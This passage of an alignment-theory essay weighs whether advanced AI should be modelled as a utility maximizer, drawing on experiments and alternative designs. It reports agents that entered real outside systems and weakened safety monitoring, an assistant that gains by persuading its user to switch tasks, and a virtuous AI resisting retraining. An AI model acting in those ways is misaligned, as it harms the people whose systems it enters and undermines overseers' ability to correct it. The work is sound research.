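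The model was plainly not maximizing its reward, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such behaviour to a runaway optimizer. It wasn't maximizing consumption either. Nothing limited how much it could consume in a single step, so an agent maximizing consumption would have entered an enormous number straight away. The steady increase by fives looks more like a text predictor continuing a sequence. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours this kind of explanation but leaves open why the failures occur only when there are two objectives.

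Another explanation that Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is that developers often train models on a weighted sum of separate scores. If an agent has ten units to divide and each unit always adds the same amount to the sum, the best plan is to put all ten where they add the most. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something like this in the task with diminishing rewards, giving all ten units to one total from step 11 onwards. On the last step this earned 0.9 points, while giving them to the other total would have earned 6.3 and slightly reduced a penalty of 460 for imbalance. When told explicitly that balance was beneficial, both models did better but still sometimes failed.

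Whether a model is maximizing a quantity or repeating a pattern matters for safety because a maximizer would have a reason to resist being stopped. The pattern itself gives a model no such reason, though a model stuck in one can still do a great deal of damage if it controls real resources.

Language models can also drift from their assigned goals. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which models traded simulated stocks. All of them drifted to some degree when they met competing objectives or had spent a long time on an intermediate goal. They drifted more by failing to sell stocks that didn't suit their assigned goal than by making new trades against it. A maximizer with a fixed goal would have sold those stocks if selling served that goal. More capable agents may drift less on such tests, and would then look more like maximizers, but also more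 like agents that simply follow instructions well.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In October, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said harmless over-persistence might explain the cases, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

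One would expect a maximizer to pursue a task recklessly if its utility function omits the harm it causes. One would expect the same of a satisficer with a hard task and no sense of which methods are off limits, since it may find that only drastic plans are good enough. Telling them apart requires knowing what the agents did once success was likely. A maximizer would keep taking precautions, while an agent that only wanted to finish would stop. The companies' verdicts concern how far the agents went to complete their tasks, which fits either description. The verdicts better support the claim that the agents pursue goals with poor limits than the claim that they maximize, because the first claim assumes less.

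Whether the agents were maximizers or simply lacked limits hardly matters to the people whose systems they entered, but it matters more to engineers. If the agents simply lacked limits, clearer boundaries and better judgement about when to stop might be enough. If they were maximizers, they could still pursue their goals through any harmful means that the boundaries didn't rule out.

### A description of character

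Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to act and why, describes a character and a way of exercising judgement. Someone who took the maximizing frame as a blueprint would instead expect it to name a quantity to maximize. Anthropic, a leading developer, evidently finds it possible, and presumably more useful, to describe what it wants without one.

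This is evidence about how people can specify an AI system, and only indirectly about how the system works. A developer can train a model toward a description of good character by rewarding answers that match it, but that training still maximizes a score. The model might also satisfy the axioms, since a kind and honest agent can have a consistent ranking of outcomes. And a model may not acquire the character its makers describe; the models that pursued their tasks recklessly in the security tests were Anthropic's own.

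## Proposals to replace the maximizing frame, and the case for keeping it

The maximizing frame has three uses in alignment theory: predicting how advanced AI will behave, giving engineers a design target, and defining rational agency. One can drop any of these and keep the others. A company that describes the character it wants its AI to have, instead of a quantity for the AI to maximize, has stopped using the frame as a design target, but its safety team could still use it to forecast what a badly trained model might do. Neither choice commits the company to a view on whether rational agents must maximize.

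Most proposals to replace the frame concern one or two of these jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address all three.

### Other ways to predict and to reason

Expected utility theory appeals to forecasters because it seems to require no knowledge of how engineers will build future systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several alternatives. In a mechanistic analysis, forecasters study what a particular training process or algorithm tends to produce. They might examine whether training on rewards would teach a system to deceive its overseers. This can give specific predictions, but they may fail if engineers switch to another method. In an economic analysis, forecasters consider what will sell. Customers who want a document translated don't need an agent with plans of its own, so AI services might spread faster than AI agents.

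Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers have neglected resource-rational analysis, the study of what a system could work out with the computation it has. In one proposal for supervising AI, for example, two systems debate in front of a judge. In theory, debate could solve a very large class of hard problems if both sides played optimally, but finding optimal play is intractable for most games.

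All these methods need facts about technology, markets or computation. This is less of a disadvantage than it seems, because a forecast based on maximization also needs facts about which utility functions future systems are likely to have.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider consistency too thin a definition of rationality. They want AI systems to reason about which preferences they ought to have, and they point to existing formal tools for doing so. An argumentation framework, for example, records which arguments attack which others and computes which ones a person can accept together. Suppose a hospital's AI is considering whether to publish patient records to help researchers find cures. Privacy counts against publishing, but removing the patients' names would meet that concern. If nothing counts against this solution, the framework accepts the case for publishing. If someone then shows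 that researchers can identify patients without their names, the framework rejects the case for publishing.

When two arguments attack each other and nothing else settles the matter, the framework yields two defensible positions without selecting one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think keeping both may be crucial for avoiding dogmatism. But the hospital must still decide whether to publish, perhaps with a 2% risk of exposing someone, and the framework has no rule for weighing that risk. Reasoning about norms therefore also seems to need a theory of choice under uncertainty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the remaining work includes connecting these systems to decision theory.

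### A reward that depends on the context

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose designing AI systems as tools that are only locally coherent. People buying groceries are usually willing to trade quality against price, even if they have no general rate for trading career against family. A tool can likewise have a complete ranking of outcomes within one task even if nobody has a ranking that covers everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observed that most AI systems at the time were tools of this kind, because the systems ran for a limited time and couldn't represent their own place in the world. Agents that work across many tasks fit this description less well, which leaves open how a general-purpose assistant could remain a tool.

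One tempting idea is a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state s and on the context c, such as the user's current instruction. When the user changes the instruction, the assistant changes what it is trying to do. But if it adds up its rewards over time, its utility is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

and it gains by getting into contexts that pay well. Suppose an assistant will work for ten days, and earns 4 a day for helping with a tax return and 10 a day for writing birthday poems. It starts with the tax return. It can spend the first day working, after which the user has a 10% chance of switching to poems, or spend the day persuading the user to switch, which earns nothing that day but raises the chance to 90%.

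| First day | Total if the user stays with taxes | Total if the user switches | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 40 (probability 0.9) | 94 (probability 0.1) | 45.4 |
| Persuade | 36 (probability 0.1) | 90 (probability 0.9) | 84.6 |

A maximizing assistant would persuade the user rather than work on the tax return. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a remedy that adapts Thornley's preferential gaps. The assistant would rank all futures that have the same schedule of contexts, but would have no preference between futures with different schedules. If it also compares its options separately for each schedule, as Thornley's agents do for each run length, it works on the tax return, because working yields 4 more whether or not the user switches.

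Nobody yet knows how to build such preferences at scale, and the training method for run lengths may not carry over to contexts. A good assistant should also sometimes change the subject. If a user mentions the symptoms of a stroke while asking about taxes, an assistant with no preference between contexts has no reason to bring up medical help, unless its designers count the warning as part of good tax help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align general assistants with the ideal of a good assistant, which presumably covers such cases. The design gives up only the model's complete ranking across contexts, so the assistant can still maximize within each one.

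### Doing mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient in February 2026, is more radical. Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. On this view, people act rationally by taking part in practices such as mathematics, art and friendship. A practice consists of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, which together tend to keep the practice going. People who value a practice promote it in its own manner, which Grietzer calls "promote x x-ingly".

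Grietzer's worked example is mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. Mathematics can be good in many ways, such as being elegant, clear or rigorous. Tao observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with others, and that the best mathematics is part of a larger story that leads to more good mathematics. A utility theorist could split this account into a measure of mathematical value and a theory of what causes more of it. Grietzer thinks the split is artificial, because the most excellent mathematics a mathematician could do now is usually also roughly what will lead to the most excellent mathematics later. There are odd exceptions, for example if a billionaire promised the field $100 billion for a leading researcher to do some long division by hand.

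The formula restricts how an agent may influence the future. A scientist who wanted only to spread the truth as widely as possible might use propaganda, bribery and fraud. One who promotes science scientifically submits her research to other scientists' judgment, so they have a chance to stop her if she is wrong. Grietzer applies the same reasoning to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI that tried to maximize its lifetime corrigibility might seize control of the world to prevent anyone from making it less corrigible, but an AI that promoted corrigibility corrigibly would not.

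Grietzer also asks whether an AI devoted to mathematics would take over resources to do more of it. A mathematician working on a proof is arguably doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, but it is less clear whether she is when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. Similarly, an AI might be doing mathematics when it opens a programming console, but the question is whether it still is when it harvests the Earth for computing power. Grietzer thinks the practice of mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude this, and calls the prospects "good, but not simple".

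Every practice also needs outside support, such as someone to build the mathematicians' offices. Grietzer hopes that this supporting work can have standards of its own, as couples therapy does. But an AI therapist devoted to one couple on Mars might still harvest the Earth to become a better therapist for them. Grietzer answers that general virtues such as kindness and honesty have to govern every practice. This is a large concession, because it means that devotion to mathematics would not make an AI safe by itself and that most of the protection comes from the virtues.

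### A rule for acting kindly

Critics of virtue-based designs object that a virtue is a policy, not a method for choosing one. Unlike "maximize expected utility," "be a loyal friend" doesn't specify how a machine should turn its predictions into a decision. A programmer could write a rule for each situation a friend might face, but every new situation would need another rule. Defenders reply that virtue includes practical wisdom, so a kind person predicts what will help. That is true of people, but a machine still needs some method for turning its predictions into a decision.

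Grietzer offers one. The agent rates each available act for kindness and adds a smaller allowance for the kindness it expects to show later:

score(a) = f(kindness of a) + g(expected future kindness after a)

Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f can be at most 10 and g at most 3:

| Act | f | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind act with little effect on the future | 8 | 1 | 9 |
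| A slightly less kind act that leads to much more kindness | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| A cruel act that leads to as much kindness as possible | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent sacrifices a little present kindness for a large future gain, but won't be cruel for any amount of future kindness.

This meets the objection, but it does so by having the agent pick the act with the highest score. Grietzer grants in a note that one can still describe such deliberation as maximizing expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. As a theory of rationality, then, the proposal departs less from the maximizing frame than its opening claim suggests. It matters more as a design target, because an agent that cares about how it acts need not have the usual tendency to seek power.

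Grietzer expects the first version of the kindness rating to come from a language model, with better versions to follow as training improves the agents. This rating is the weak point, because an agent that searches for the highest-rated act may find one that the model wrongly rates as kind, which is the problem quantilizers address. A commenter on The Gradient's newsletter accepted that the formula captures something real but doubted that this form of rationality is natural for AIs. Grietzer argues that successful kindness reinforces the habit of kindness, whereas a maximizer risks creating parts of itself that take over. For example, a government that funds its secret police according to how many enemies of democracy they report may end up with police who distort its aims. The example is persuasive about governments, but only experiments could show whether AI training works the same way.

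### Character as a target

Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral machines*, had already argued that safety research should aim for virtue in the long term. They hold that utility functions, goals and preferences have no ethical significance in themselves, and that people can be sure human-level AI is safe only if it has something like moral character. Their premise is close to the neutrality claim, but they don't count neutrality as a merit. They think researchers lose something by replacing ethical concepts with ones that are easier to compute.

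*Aligning to Virtues*, an online post from 2026, compares virtues with goals, rules and obedience as targets for AI alignment. An AI with goals for the world has a reason to acquire power, which brings it into conflict with people who have other goals or don't trust it. Fixed rules are safer but rigid, since something harmless for one AI to do might be very harmful if a million did it. An obedient AI can help its user harm other people. The post recommends integrity, honour, kindness and dutifulness instead. An AI with a rule against lying might still mislead people, whereas an honest one would try to make sure they understood it correctly.

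Commenters replied that words like "kindness" and "duty" don't specify to whom an AI should be kind or to what it owes a duty, and that people who all praise integrity may disagree about what it requires. Virtues can also go wrong when someone pursues them too hard, as when courage becomes recklessness. An agent can also redescribe a situation to suit itself, so that attacking an opponent who has broken his word may start to look like justice. Another commenter asked how anyone would select the virtues without first working out which have the best consequences. The reply was that comparing consequences could be one method among several, along with relying on the processes that produced today's virtues and letting people try different virtues in different AIs.

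In one exchange about who should run the US aviation regulator, a commenter preferred a cold calculator of consequences to an honest AI that didn't think hard about whether planes would crash. Another replied that a superintelligent calculator whose only aim was to prevent crashes would destroy every plane and everyone able to build one. Neither AI fairly represents its type, because a conscientious regulator cares about crashes and a sensible utility function gives some value to flying.

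*Aligning to Virtues* also suggests that a virtuous AI might keep its values when someone tries to retrain it to cause harm. This resistance would be useful if developers had instilled the right virtues, but it would make any mistakes harder to correct. *Aligning to Virtues* acknowledges that virtues give an AI more leeway and so make it harder to tell whether training has worked. This adds to the concern, because developers would also find it harder to notice their mistakes.

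### Prediction without agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose restricting agency itself. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if engineers give one class twice the weight of another.

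Their alternative, Scientist AI, produces theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Given the data and the system's starting assumptions, each question has one correct probability, so an ideal version could not choose an answer for its effects. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

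In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how training might keep such a system free of goals. If someone writes "I must not be switched off", the system records that this person wrote it and does not treat the sentence as a fact or as something to imitate. Training also uses a fixed dataset, so what happens after people act on a prediction doesn't affect the training that produced it. Training therefore doesn't reward the system for changing the world, even in ways that would make the world easier to predict.

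They prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective and find the share of dangerous ones in each group before training. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most by which training could multiply the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and that C is small because training has no signal that favours such errors. The theorem gives no values for R or C, so the case for a low probability depends mostly on these arguments. They also describe what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but do not yet provide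 a complete algorithm for it.

The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results. Someone also has to decide which outcomes the guardrail should count as harmful and how much risk is acceptable, and accurate predictions can't settle either question.

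Even this proposal uses the maximizing frame to make predictions. Its case against building agents rests partly on the claim that if an AI could take control of the mechanism that issues its rewards, doing so and protecting itself would be the best way to maximize reward.

### Why keep an idealization?

Defenders of maximization can defend it as a useful idealization, like ignoring air resistance when calculating how a stone falls. Once a theorist specifies the options, probabilities and utilities, the model yields a definite choice, which makes it possible to prove results. The quantilizer's guarantee and the theorems about power both depend on this precision. Some of the rival proposals also maximize something, including Kosoy's version of the quantilizer and Grietzer's kind agent. Even if real AI systems only approximate a maximizer, an approximation may be all a forecaster needs.

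But physicists know when air resistance matters, as it does for a feather, and nobody knows similarly well when maximization is a suitable model for advanced AI. Forecasts also depend heavily on assumptions about goals, as Shah's twitching robot shows. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, recommends using several models of advanced AI together, including expected utility theory, game theory and informal accounts of what it is to have a goal. Maximization would then remain a useful model but would no longer be the default.

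### Planning for the worst case

One defense of the maximizing frame is that safeguards able to hold against an agent that can find the best plan for any goal should also hold against less capable agents. A bank similarly designs its vault to stop skilled burglars, assuming it will also stop clumsy ones. It is safer to overestimate a future AI, which wastes some effort, than to underestimate it, which could be disastrous. Someone can accept this argument and still think real systems are quite unlikely to be maximizers.

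The argument works well for safeguards that resemble a vault, but a maximizer isn't the worst case for every safeguard. In the BioBlue experiment, GPT-4o mini kept raising its consumption despite a heavy penalty for excess. An engineer who assumed that the model maximized its reward would have expected the penalty to work. Safeguards that rely on incentives therefore need testing against erratic agents as well as clever ones. Other safeguards work only because the agent isn't a maximizer, so an engineer who planned only for maximizers would never use them. Thornley's preferential gaps are meant to work this way.

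### Training that rewards results

Another argument for the frame starts from how developers train AI. Results are usually easier to score than conduct. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of the day, but a court may take years to decide whether the trades were legal. Training on results favours whatever behaviour achieves them, including behaviour nobody asked for. Bengio and colleagues agree about this mechanism, and attribute goals that designers never specified partly to the imitation of human text and partly to training that rewards a model's outputs for their effects on the people judging them.

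This is a good reason to expect AI agents to pursue results, but a weaker reason to expect them to maximize. Suppose a training method has a model attempt a task eight times, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and learns only from differences between the marks. Once the model passes 99.9% of the time, all eight attempts will pass in more than 99% of cases, and the model learns nothing from those cases. Training therefore puts very little pressure on it to go from 99.9% to 99.99%. A score with no ceiling, such as profit, keeps up the pressure for longer, so how far training pushes an agent toward maximizing depends partly on the score that developers choose. Developers could also reward conduct, or train a predictor without rewarding results at all. Either choice may reduce performance, as Google DeepMind's researchers expect satisficers and quantilizers to do.

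### Would competition favour maximizers?

Developers who choose a gentler design may lose to rivals who don't. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* argued that an AI committed to playing fair is poorly placed to beat one that will do whatever it takes. Bengio and colleagues think commercial and military competition is already selecting for more autonomous AI. If so, the world could fill with hard optimizers even if few people wanted them. The pressure toward coherence that Grace describes would add to this, since agents that work against themselves waste resources.

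Bales replies that behaving exactly like a maximizer has considerable drawbacks and limited benefits. Satisfying the axioms protects an agent against money pumps, but this matters only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and is able to. Fraud, threats and superior information work just as well against an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. The effort of making an agent coherent could instead have gone into improving its grasp of finance, and exact maximization is intractable when the agent's picture of the world is detailed.

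Another problem arises if an AI designs its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences might prefer A to C, and would then pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor would be paying to make things worse.

Bales also points to company boards, which operate in ruthless markets and often decide by majority vote. A board's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each director's ranking is transitive, just as a language model's choices can if they come from a mixture of rankings. In principle, someone could exploit such a board by charging it for each trade around the cycle. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because this seldom happens or because voting has advantages that make up for it. Bales concludes that competitive pressure may push advanced AI partway toward behaving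 like a maximizer, especially in situations that it often meets or where others are likely to exploit it.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks competition will force AI systems to satisfy the axioms. It is less reassuring about ruthlessness, because an agent with a few circular preferences can still pursue most of its aims ruthlessly. Whether ruthless agents win depends on the contest. When agents deal with each other repeatedly and can check each other's records, an honest one may get better terms, and *Aligning to Virtues* predicts that virtues will help AIs cooperate in this way. Honesty helps less when a single victory decides the outcome.

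Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end a race of this kind, and they hope agreement will be easier if non-agentic systems can supply many of the benefits people want from AI. If they are right that the race favours dangerous agents, governments have a reason to restrain it. But their forecast does not support the idea that a rational agent must be a maximizer, and a developer who believed the forecast would still need another reason to think a maximizer was worth building.
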